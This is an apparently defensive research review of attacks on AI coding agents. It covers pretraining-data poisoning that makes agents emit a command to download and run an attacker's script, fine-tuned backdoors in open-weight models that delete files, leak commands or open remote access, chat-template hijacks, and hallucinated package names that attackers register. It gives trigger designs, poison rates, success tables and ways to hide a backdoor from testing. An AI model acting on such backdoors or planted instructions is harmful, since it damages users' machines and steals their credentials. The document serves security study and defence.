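For a single run this is largely right. A person in a hurry may be no better at spotting a false address than an agent, and possibly worse, because software can consistently check every address. Agents mainly change the number of runs. To use invented numbers, suppose that one in 10,000 generated programs that contact an outside service uses a fraudulent address. Someone who runs five such programs a day will run a bad one about every five and a half years. An agent that runs 200 a day will run a bad one about every 50 days, and a company with 100 of those agents will run about two a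 day. An error too rare for one person to worry about can therefore become routine for a company, even if agents are exactly as careful as people.

The user in the wallet theft spent several rounds copying code and error messages back and forth, and could have looked at the script again in each one. An agent can go through the same rounds in a minute or two while its user does something else, which removes those pauses. Errors may even increase the risk. Falcon Internet's blog post *Clean GitHub Repos Are Tricking AI Coding Agents Into Running Malware* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN security team in which agents ran malware as part of trying to recover from an error.

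The user also had to provide the key personally, which was the clearest warning. An agent running under the user's account may be able to read a key from a file without asking. OECD's *TrapDoor Malware Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Steal Crypto and Credentials* (2026) records a campaign that used prompt injection to steal wallet data and cloud keys through coding assistants. A poisoned model running in such an assistant would have the same access.

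It also helps if someone is watching after the key is stolen. The thieves took up to 30 minutes to empty the wallet, long enough for a user who realised the mistake to move the money elsewhere. If an agent sends the key overnight, the user may not find out until morning.

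## Poisoned pretraining data that makes an agent run a remote script

In the wallet theft, ChatGPT probably found the thieves' address through a live web search, so that case doesn't show whether text learned in training could do similar damage. Hu and colleagues tested this in October 2026. They planted text in the data used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from web pages, and then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest agent produced a command to download and run an attacker's script in about half of attempts.

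### What the attacker controls

The attacker in this experiment can only add documents to the pretraining data, up to 0.1% of the total text. They can't see the model's design or the rest of its data, and they can't change any later training. They also don't know what standing instructions or tools the finished agent will have, or how its harness will format messages. Anyone who publishes text online is in this position if a developer collects the text.

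The planted command always downloads a script from the same web address, but the attacker controls that script and can rewrite it after the model ships, so they don't have to decide in advance what the attack will do. They could serve a harmless script while the developer tests the model, then replace it months later with one that steals credentials. The model only has to learn one short command, however complicated the script becomes.

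The fixed address is also a weakness, because a company that discovers the address can block it, and a registrar can take it away from the attacker. Either step stops the attack without retraining the model. But the model would still produce the command, so anyone who later gained control of the address could use the backdoor.

### Building the agents

Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the published design of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, with poison making up 0.1% of the text in the main runs. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the poison documents and vary the topic and style so that only the link between trigger and command stayed the same. The more successful kind of poison covered 10,000 topics in 50 styles, or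 500,000 combinations.

The models then went through three stages of clean training, called post-training. In fine-tuning, they learned to imitate about 135,000 good answers, half of them to command-line tasks, plus about 15,000 examples of safe behaviour. In preference training, they learned to favour the better answer in each of 9,369 pairs. In reinforcement learning, they attempted 200 command-line tasks while a program checked the results, and training made the successful kinds of answer more likely.

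Hu and colleagues ran each main experiment three times with different random starting points. They also put an unpoisoned model of each size through the same stages.

### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

One kind of poisoned document demonstrated the behaviour through a made-up conversation in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant answered with the command. The attacker can't know which message format the developer will choose, so the conversations used 32 formats, none of which the finished agents used.

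The other kind of document looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a changelog, a forum answer or a manual page, and presented the rule linking the trigger to the command as a fact. It contained no example of an assistant following the rule.

Demonstrations worked much worse than stated rules, even though they look more like what the agent will later see. After all three stages of clean training, the 4-billion-parameter agents poisoned with stated rules produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with the better trigger, compared with 3.2% for those poisoned with demonstrations.

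Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a habit of responding, which clean conversations later overwrite. They suggest that stated rules instead teach something closer to a belief about how a system works, which lessons in using tools don't correct. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. The stated rules were also more varied, with 50 styles compared to 20 for the demonstrations.

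The result means poisoned training data can be hard to filter out. A program can search for text formatted like a chat log, but a stated rule looks much like the millions of legitimate documents that tell readers which command to run.

### A rare trigger and an ordinary one

The rare trigger was a string of characters that doesn't occur in normal text. An attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent would read, such as a web page. Hu and colleagues tested it by adding a short note to an unrelated command-line task. The note contained the string and looked like, for example, part of a support ticket or a chat message.

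The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker doesn't need to plant anything after training, and the victim's own request can set off the backdoor. After fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate in the largest agents was 92.0% on paths that never appeared in the poison documents and 92.2% on paths that did.

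The ordinary trigger did far better than the rare one, but some of the gap may come from the requests used with each trigger. Prompts with the ordinary trigger were requests to set something up. In a published example, the request is to use a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script is a natural response. For the rare trigger, Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded requests to download or install things. The poison still supplied the attacker's address, because the unpoisoned models never produced the command on either set of prompts.

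### What counts as a success

The headline figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contains the command. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a released agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But it can make a rare event look common. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing the command, the chance of at least one success in 32 is:

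1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.275, or 27.5%

The appendix also gives the rate for a single attempt, which is closer to a user's risk when asking once. The table shows both rates for stated rules after all the clean training, averaged over three runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
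| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

For the ordinary trigger in the largest model, the attack is serious by either measure. The rare trigger looks much weaker on a single attempt, succeeding less than once in 50 tries. Results also vary widely between models trained with the same recipe. At 1.7 billion parameters, success rates over 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, so an attacker would depend partly on luck.

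The experiment tried each prompt 32 times, so the attempts weren't independent. In the run where the rare trigger worked best, 3.96% of single attempts succeeded. Independent attempts at that rate would have produced at least one success on about 73% of prompts, but only 20.0% of prompts had one. The successes were concentrated on certain prompts, and most prompts never produced the command.

The 32-attempt figure can therefore also understate the danger. If a company's agents encounter the rare trigger in 32 different tasks, each as likely to set off the attack as a randomly chosen test prompt, the chance of at least one success is 73%, not 20%.

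### Clean training made the backdoor usable

Clean training after the poisoning strengthened the backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter models with the ordinary trigger. The 32-attempt rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining, with one run at 1.3% and another at 85.0%. It rose to 92.0% after fine-tuning and stayed about the same after preference training (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%).

Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the message format. A freshly pretrained model hasn't learned to answer requests in the agent's format, so it seldom produces a usable command. Fine-tuning teaches it the format, which lets it produce the planted command as well as legitimate ones.

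The developer would have had little reason for suspicion. None of the poisoned agents produced the command on 300 normal command-line requests. On the rare-trigger tasks, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was removed or replaced by something harmless. Hu and colleagues don't report an equivalent test for the ordinary trigger, using the same kind of setup request with paths that lack the company's name, so it's unclear how closely that backdoor is tied to the name. A backdoor that also fired without the name would reach more victims, but testers would be more likely to notice it.

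The poison didn't reduce the models' abilities either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, and the unpoisoned one averaged 58.3%. In the command-line test, the poisoned agents started with the right command 67.2% of the time and matched the reference answer exactly 11.5% of the time. The unpoisoned agent scored 64.6% and 11.9%.

### A command is not yet a break-in

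Hu and colleagues used a program to count responses containing a command that downloads from the attacker's address and runs the result. A command counted even if no machine executed it. They had another language model inspect a sample of the commands, and it judged that 98.5% of those from the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those from the rare one would download and run the script if pasted into a terminal.

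The experiment therefore measures only the first step of the chain for direct actions. If each of the other two steps has the made-up 90% chance used earlier, a 50.9% chance of emitting the command becomes a 41% chance of harm. Hu and colleagues recommend a harness that checks commands before running them, which could greatly reduce the chance of harm.

The test also gave each agent one short response per attempt. A real agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a turn and see the same file path in many of them, which could give the backdoor more chances. But a more capable model might recognise the command as dangerous. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

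### Fewer documents, and the 250-document result

To poison 0.1% of the pretraining text, the attacker needs about half a million documents. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, with one run for each amount.

| Poison documents | Share of text | At least one success in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
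| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

With 2,500 documents, the agent still produced the command on 1.4% of the prompts in a single run, or about 14 out of 1,000. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger. The smallest amount of poisoned data worked slightly better than the middle amount, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance.

They also argue that filters would have to catch nearly all the poison to work. These figures suggest that an imperfect filter could still help, because removing 90% of the documents cut the 32-attempt rate from 20.0% to 0.8%. But chance may also explain much of that drop, because in another single run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens had a rate of 20.8% with the same 50,000 documents.

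The 2025 experiment described earlier needed only 250 documents to make models produce gibberish. But when Hu and colleagues tried that number in five runs, covering all three model sizes and both triggers, the attack's success rate after clean training was 0.0% each time.

The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the poisoned documents differed in length. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the 250 gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained roughly an eighth as much text, while 2,500 contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the earlier total. Anthropic, which took part in the 2025 study, notes in its summary that an attacker who can get one page into a training set could simply make the page longer.

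Gibberish is also easier to plant than an exact command, and the 2025 study measured it straight after pretraining, without any post-training that might have removed it. In the study's additional tests with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further clean training gradually weakened the effect. But simple behaviours can survive post-training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a backdoor that disrupts the model's answers survived when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned. With 0.1% poisoned, three of the paper's four attacks on text output survived.

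### Getting the text into a training set

Hu and colleagues added their poisoned documents to a pretraining dataset that had already been filtered. A real attacker would first have to get those documents collected and past the filters.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to place material where developers would collect it. The first exploits datasets that list web addresses and have users download the content themselves. Some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one can change what later users download. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections.

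The second method targets Wikipedia, which is more relevant to language models. Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied. The copy will keep the edit even if a volunteer later removes it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could affect 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits to test this, and they acknowledged that blocked accounts and editing limits would reduce the number. They also looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-address method in two image collections and found none.

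Comment sections give attackers access to many more sites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive from which FineWeb is made, and found comments on 3.4% of them. When they replaced existing comments with their own text in saved copies of pages, 71.9% of the replacements survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those also survived the filters of an open training dataset.

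0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker who picked pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents through. Choosing only pages that already have comments raises the success rate to about one in 25. At that rate, 2,500 documents would take about 63,000 comments, which automated accounts could plausibly post. The 500,000 documents in the main experiment would take more than 12 million.

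These numbers are probably too favourable to the attacker, because Graf and colleagues never posted to live sites, where moderators, login requirements and spam filters would block some comments. A backdoor planted through comments might also be weaker than one planted through Hu and colleagues' documents, because the comments were only about 37 words long and sat inside other people's pages, while the documents were several times longer and stood alone.

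Real campaigns have already put a lot of text into Common Crawl. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counts roughly 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin propaganda sites, by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That is far more than 2,500 documents, but a page in the archive may never reach a model. DFRLab also tried to get a large Meta model to reproduce text from another Russian operation, which had nearly 10,000 archived pages, and failed.

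### Larger models, other training stages and subtler flaws

The biggest unknown is how well the attack would work on a leading commercial model, which is far larger than 4 billion parameters. Average success rose with model size for both triggers, and Hu and colleagues expect the largest models to be at least as vulnerable. But when Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one brand over another, larger models kept less of the bias after clean fine-tuning. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Those models were mostly smaller than Hu and colleagues', and favouring a brand is a different behaviour from producing a command, so neither trend is strong evidence about a leading model.

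Commercial post-training is also likely to be much more extensive than that in Hu and colleagues' experiment, where fine-tuning the largest model took less than eight hours on eight processors and reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks. More clean training might weaken the backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that clean fine-tuning of coding models that already had a backdoor cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% in one model and to 7% in a larger one.

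The amount of poison needed at that scale is just as uncertain. If success depends on the poisoned share of the data, an attacker would need about 53 million documents of the length Hu and colleagues used to reach 0.1% of the 10.6 trillion training tokens for JetBrains' Mellum2. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents, as in the gibberish experiment, half a million might be enough. The small single runs are too noisy to show which is true for a planted command.

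Many developers now add mid-training between pretraining and post-training, in which the model trains on a larger share of high-quality data. Hu and colleagues didn't include this stage. Mid-training might weaken the backdoor by adding clean text, or strengthen it if poisoned text written like good technical documentation got into the high-quality data.

They also planted one fixed command, which a model can memorise word for word. A subtle flaw suited to each project is harder to learn, because the model has to understand the code and write something different every time. It would also be harder to catch, since there would be no single address or command to search for. *Poison with Style* shows that a model can learn such behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data. For one category of flaw, its poisoned model wrote vulnerable code 90.9% of the time with the trigger and 5.8% without it. But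 developers usually choose fine-tuning data themselves, so an outsider would find it much harder to plant data there than on the open web. It is still unknown whether planted web pages alone could teach a model to write such flaws, and whether the behaviour would survive post-training as well as a fixed command does.

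## Tampered open-weight models inside real coding tools

The attacker in Hu and colleagues' experiment could only slip text into someone else's pretraining data and hope the backdoor survived later training. An attacker who tampers with a finished model and publishes it has far more control. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model by downloading its weights (the numbers it learned in training), training them further and sharing the result.

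In *Kerkoporta*, published in November 2026, Syros and colleagues tested this attack by training backdoors into two small open-weight models and running them in three coding harnesses. When the agent came across the trigger, the most successful model carried out the attacker's action 96.2% of the time.

### Earlier backdoored agents

In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained backdoors into three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters and tested the models as agents that ran commands on a Linux computer, navigated websites or shopped online. The payloads made the agents download malware, click a hidden button or buy a product the attacker had chosen. Poisoned examples made up half of the fine-tuning data but numbered no more than 500.

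The agents took the attacker's action in 85% to 100% of test cases when the trigger was present, depending on the model, task and training method, and never took it when the trigger was absent. Attack success rates stayed at 90% or more after further fine-tuning on clean data. Clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoor much more in the experiments by Zhan and colleagues described earlier, so whether a backdoor survives probably depends a lot on the model and the training that follows.

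*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that handled simulated customer service or browsed websites. The payload sent the user's private information to an outside server. In the customer-service test, adding 40 poisoned examples to about 4,000 clean ones had no effect. The attack succeeded 1% of the time with 80 poisoned examples and 97% of the time with 100.

After backdoored models were fine-tuned on thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning on clean customer-service tasks raised the share of tasks completed from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success stayed above 99%. The training rewarded task completion, and an agent can leak a customer's address and still complete its task.

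Boisvert and colleagues also found a less direct route. Developers often record a strong "teacher" agent attempting many tasks, then train a cheaper model on the recordings. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or tool that the teacher uses, and if the teacher follows them, its mistake becomes a training example. After this training, the rate at which the cheaper customer-service agent followed the hidden instructions rose from 17% to 100%. The web agent's rate rose from 41% to 92%.

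In the direct-poisoning tests, the agents faced tasks very similar to those in their training data. The results therefore don't show whether a backdoor would work in a stranger's project, as an attacker who publishes a coding model needs it to.

### A valid tool call runs like any other

In Syros and colleagues' study, the attacker controls the model's fine-tuning but has no control once the model is public. They can't choose who downloads it, which harness the victim uses or what the victim's machine contains, so the backdoor has to stay inactive until its trigger appears and then work without the attacker's help.

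Standard tool calls make it easier for one backdoor to work in different agents. The agents in *BadAgent* wrote their actions as ordinary text, and each agent's software had to work out what to run. A backdoor trained for one agent's text format might therefore do nothing in another. Current harnesses specify the arguments each tool accepts and can run any call that meets those requirements.

A malicious tool call can meet the harness's format requirements as easily as a legitimate one. The format specifies the requested action but does not show whether a backdoor caused the request. Unless a permission rule or other run-time check blocks the call, the harness executes it.

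The agent's execution privileges limit how much damage it can do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) compares the same hidden behaviour in several settings. A local chat model with no tools can write misleading text but can't delete anything itself. An agent in a disposable workspace can destroy that workspace, but its owner can restore it from a saved copy. Agents that share memory, broad tools and login credentials could damage many machines at once.

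Syros and colleagues used three payloads that need different privileges:

- One deletes the files in the project, which requires only permission to change them.
- Another sends the attacker a copy of every command the user runs later. It needs to change the user's account settings and reach the internet.
- The last opens remote access to the machine, which works only if the attacker can connect to it.

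Cutting off the network would stop the last two payloads but not the deletion. However, the victim would soon notice missing files and could recover most of them if the project had a recent copy elsewhere. The other two payloads run alongside the agent's normal work, and the agent can finish the task and report only the task.

### Training and testing the models

Syros and colleagues used Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on ordinary computers. For clean training data, they recorded a much larger Qwen3.5 model solving about 2,400 coding tasks in Claude Code. They then added poisoned recordings, each paired with a matching clean recording without the trigger or payload. The clean matches taught the models to respond to the trigger rather than to something else in the recording.

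Their "poison rate" is the number of poisoned recordings divided by the number of original clean ones. A rate of 50% therefore means about 1,200 poisoned recordings. Because of the matching clean recordings, these make up only a quarter of the final training set:

1,200 / (2,400 + 1,200 + 1,200) = 25%

The trigger was a made-up word in a file's name or contents. The agent read it while doing a harmless task, such as listing a project's files or summarising its documentation. A filter might recognise the instructions in a prompt injection, but this word means nothing to anyone who doesn't know about the backdoor. An attacker still has to get the word into a project that the victim's agent will read.

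The main tests used five open-source projects that weren't in the training data. For each combination of model, payload and poison rate, the agent ran 20 times per project with the trigger and 20 times without it. An attack counted as a success only if the harness ran the payload and the payload had its intended effect.

This measure covers the whole chain for direct actions. But Syros and colleagues left human approval out of the study, so the results apply to agents working without supervision and don't measure how often a person would have refused the call.

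### How often the action took effect

The table gives the average success rate across the five unfamiliar projects in Claude Code.

| Payload | Parameters | 25% poison rate | 50% poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the project's files | 4 billion | 63.4% | 84.4% |
| Delete the project's files | 9 billion | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Leak later commands | 4 billion | 32.7% | 94.8% |
| Leak later commands | 9 billion | 58.4% | 84.1% |
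| Open remote access | 4 billion | 44.3% | 89.7% |
| Open remote access | 9 billion | 57.9% | 89.0% |

With nobody to approve the calls, every payload the model emitted took effect in 11 of these 12 combinations. The exception was the smaller model's leak at the 25% rate, where it emitted the payload in 41.3% of runs but sometimes got it wrong.

At poison rates of 10% or less, the attack never worked in the unfamiliar projects, but this result covers only the leak payload in Claude Code. If each test used the usual 100 runs, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

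At the 25% poison rate, the backdoor already succeeded between 85.9% and 100% of the time on new tasks of the same kind as the training data, but the models didn't reliably apply it to other kinds of tasks.

Results also varied widely between projects. At the 25% rate, the smaller model deleted the files in every run on one project and in none on another, although both had the trigger in a file the agent was asked to read. The study doesn't explain the difference. An attacker targeting a particular victim would have trouble predicting whether the attack would work.

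The rates exclude runs in which the agent never encountered the trigger. For the smaller model's leak at the 50% rate, this happened in 10 of 100 runs. The attack succeeded in 85 of the other 90, so its success rate over all runs was 85%, not 94.8%.

The payload almost never ran without the trigger. The only exception among these combinations was the larger model's remote-access payload at the 50% rate, which ran in 5 of 20 clean runs on one project. A few untriggered runs like these could expose the attack before it reached its target.

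### The model writes down that it has seen the trigger

Qwen3.5 models write out their reasoning before they act, and in the poisoned recordings this reasoning explicitly mentioned the trigger and the payload. When Syros and colleagues removed those passages, the leak's success rate in unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to 0.0% for the larger one.

The version without those passages essentially applies the *BadAgent* method to newer models. The high success rates from 2024 therefore don't carry over to current reasoning models in new surroundings, at least with this training set. An attacker has to do more work than Wang and colleagues did.

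The reasoning could also help defenders, because a person or program reading it could see the model mention the trigger. But Syros and colleagues cite other research in which poisoned models produced the attacker's output while their written reasoning looked harmless, and they suggest that similar training could hide this backdoor too.

### From one harness to another

All the poisoned recordings came from Claude Code. Syros and colleagues then ran the models, unchanged, in OpenAI's Codex and in Pi, an open-source harness.

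| Harness | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex | 37.3% | 63.0% |

Success probably fell furthest in Codex because its command tool requires a differently structured call. Pi's tool is much closer to Claude Code's. In one project, the attack failed completely in Codex with both models. Still, an attacker who doesn't care which downloaders become victims could accept a 37% success rate, since reaching them takes no extra effort.

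An attacker can also limit the backdoor to one harness. Syros and colleagues trained another version to activate only when both the trigger word and a tool found only in Claude Code were present. It then succeeded 62.8% of the time with the smaller model and 95.0% with the larger. Removing the tool or switching to Pi reduced the success rate to zero.

This makes testing harder. A company could try the model in a chat window or a different harness, even with the right trigger word, and see nothing wrong. It would have to test the model in the harness its developers use, with the same tools switched on, and still have to guess the trigger.

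### Coding scores before and after

People are unlikely to adopt a tampered model if it writes poor code. The backdoor training made both models worse, so Syros and colleagues followed it with brief reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. The table shows average scores on two benchmarks, TerminalBench-Lite for work in a terminal and SWE-bench Verified for fixing real software problems. It also shows attack success for the leak payload.

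| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4 billion, after backdoor training | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4 billion, after reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9 billion, after backdoor training | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9 billion, after reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

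The extra training left the backdoor intact in both models. It also repaired the smaller model's performance, which ended up better than the original's on one benchmark and only two points worse on the other.

The full scores for the larger model don't support Syros and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost ability. The tampered version finished 4.4 points below the original on one benchmark and 7 points below on the other. The recovery looks much better when runs that exceeded the time limit are left out, with the tampered version scoring 57.8% against the original's 51.3% on TerminalBench-Lite and 57.9% against 59.2% on SWE-bench Verified. But a developer whose agent runs out of time still doesn't have a solution. Anyone who ran the full benchmarks on both versions would have a reason to prefer the original, but not necessarily to suspect a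 backdoor.

### Why a 50% poison rate can't be compared with 0.1%

Neither the poisoning rate nor the number of poisoned examples shows whether this attack is more efficient than the pretraining attack. This attack seems to need a poisoning rate hundreds of times higher than the pretraining attack's 0.1%, but it used far fewer poisoned examples. Syros and colleagues used 600 to 1,200 recordings, while Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents.

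An outsider who plants web pages in pretraining data controls only a tiny part of that data, so the poison rate matters a great deal for that attack. Someone fine-tuning their own model can set the rate as high as they like, and even 50% takes little work beyond making the extra recordings.

The training stages also differ. Hu and colleagues measured poison as a share of 100 billion tokens, and their models then went through three stages of clean training. Syros and colleagues measured it against about 2,400 recordings near the end of training, and only their own repair stage came afterward.

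The trigger can change the result just as much. Hu and colleagues got their best results with ordinary file paths that fitted the user's request, whereas the trigger here was a made-up word. In Boisvert and colleagues' web test, a natural-looking trigger succeeded 98.2% of the time at a 5% poison rate, compared with 8.4% for a random string of the same length.

For its headline figure, the pretraining study counted a prompt as a success if the model wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts. The rates here are the share of individual runs in which the action took effect, excluding runs where the trigger never appeared.

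The failure at 10% suggests that an attacker who can contribute only a small part of somebody else's fine-tuning data might not produce a backdoor that works in new projects. But Boisvert and colleagues reached 97% on familiar tasks with a poison rate of 2.5%, so that failure is little reassurance to a developer who trains an agent for one narrow job.

### Attackers have cheaper options

Attackers may have little reason to train a backdoor into a model, because ordinary malware is easier. Some model file formats can run code as soon as the user loads the file. Matsuoka cites a report by the security company JFrog of about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an attacker remote access when loaded. He considers this kind of attack easier to carry out reliably than a learned backdoor. Attackers can also use malicious software packages, which require no machine learning.

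An attacker can even control a model's tool calls without changing its weights. Many model files include a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model receives. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed fewer than ten lines of such templates so that the templates added hidden instructions whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The altered templates hijacked agents' tools in two benchmarks, got past every prompt-injection defence in those benchmarks and passed Hugging Face's automatic security scans.

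Criminals already use this method. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. Two had a program for controlling Windows computers hidden at the end of the model file, and their templates made the model output a request for the user to run a command that would unpack it. In another campaign, a trigger phrase activated a template instruction for a coding agent to download and run a script. The download count may include repeat downloads by the same person, and it doesn't measure how many computers the attackers reached.

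The objection is convincing when the attacker wants quick results. A template can produce the same kind of tool call as a learned backdoor, with the same privileges and so the same potential damage. The template takes a few lines of text instead of thousands of training examples.

The known cases don't rule out learned backdoors, however. Düzgün's scan looked for altered templates and hidden data, and a learned backdoor leaves neither. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to August 2026 and found no public case of a dormant backdoor causing widespread destruction. That is some evidence that such attacks are rare, although an attack that quietly stole data might never become public.

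### What a learned backdoor adds, and what it costs

A learned backdoor's main advantage is that it's hard to find and remove. By contrast, someone can read a suspicious template or compare it with the original developer's version. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 different templates across roughly 180,000 repositories in April 2026, so a platform could plausibly check them all. Düzgün's free tool finds altered templates and hidden programs, then rebuilds the file with its weights unchanged. A learned backdoor is stored in those weights, so rebuilding the file would preserve it.

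Current tests for tampered weights can also be impractical. Boisvert and colleagues tried a method that looks for unusual activity linked to fine-tuning changes. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks. They attribute the false alarms to a mismatch between the data used to calibrate the method and the agents' real tasks. A better match might help, but a user who downloads a stranger's model may not know what data to choose.

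A learned backdoor can also spread through honest developers who fine-tune a tampered model on clean data. The backdoor may survive, as it did in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, and the developers then release the new model under a name that users trust. A malicious template is less likely to spread this way because a developer can replace it without retraining the model.

The attack requires modest computing power. Syros and colleagues trained the backdoor on one data-centre processor and used four for the reinforcement learning. They also needed thousands of recorded tasks, detailed knowledge of the target harness and the skill to repair the model afterwards.

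The attacker then has to persuade people to use the model and get their agents to read the trigger. Victims may use a different harness or switch to a newer model before the trigger reaches them. Developers who want the best coding results may never consider a model this small, and the study doesn't show how well the method works on larger ones. These drawbacks make the attack better suited to gaining long-term access to a valuable target than to opportunistic theft. That could change if platforms begin checking templates and blocking unsafe files, because easier attacks would then become less reliable.

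## Package names that agents invent or trust, and then install

An attacker who uses a malicious package instead of a backdoored model still has to get someone to install it. Coding agents make this easier because models sometimes name packages that don't exist, and agents often install whatever a project's files specify. Anyone can register an unclaimed package name and choose what code it installs.

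### Why an install can run code at once

Most software relies on packages, which are ready-made code that other people publish in public registries. The main registry is PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A program called a package manager downloads a package by name, along with any other packages that package depends on.

Some packages need preparation before they work, so package managers let authors include code that runs during installation. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) describe three forms of this code: setup files in Python packages, post-install scripts in npm packages, and build scripts in Rust packages. The code runs with the permissions of whoever started the install. A Python package can also contain malicious code that runs only when a program first loads the package, which an agent may do seconds after the install to check that it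 worked.

Registries do little to prevent this. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a first upload.

A wrong package name is harmless while nobody owns it, because the install fails. Once an attacker registers the name, the same command succeeds and runs the attacker's code. Unlike in the chain for direct actions, the attacker has to register the name before the agent tries to install it, but doesn't need to tamper with the model. A developer who got the name from autocomplete would still have to run the install, and might look the package up first, whereas an agent can choose the name, install the package and load it within one turn.

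A hallucinated package is one that a model names but that doesn't exist. Slopsquatting means registering such names to catch people who install them.

### react-codeshift: one invented name in 237 repositories

Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces the history of react-codeshift, a JavaScript package that nobody had ever published, even though hundreds of projects included instructions for agents to run it. A language model seems to have blended the names of two real tools: jscodeshift, which rewrites JavaScript code automatically, and react-codemod, which does the same for projects that use React, a popular library for building web pages.

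The name react-codeshift first appeared on 17 October 2025, when someone added 47 model-written "skills" to a public repository, apparently without reviewing them. Skills are text files containing instructions for an agent on how to do a particular kind of task. At least two of the 47 included an instruction to run react-codeshift with npx, a tool that downloads a package from npm if necessary and then runs it.

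Other people copied the files, and by January 2026 the name was in 237 GitHub repositories, none of them major projects. About 100 were direct copies of the original project. One user had put the name in more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated the instructions into Japanese.

Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, registered the name on 14 January 2026 with a harmless placeholder. The package had about 74 downloads that day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. An unused new package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from scanners and sites that copy the registry, and none after that. Eriksen concludes that the 12 later downloads came from agents following the skills.

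This is plausible, but download counts don't show whether an agent or a person requested the package. A person could have pasted the command from one of the files. Npx also prompts for confirmation before downloading a new package, and the counts don't show who agreed.

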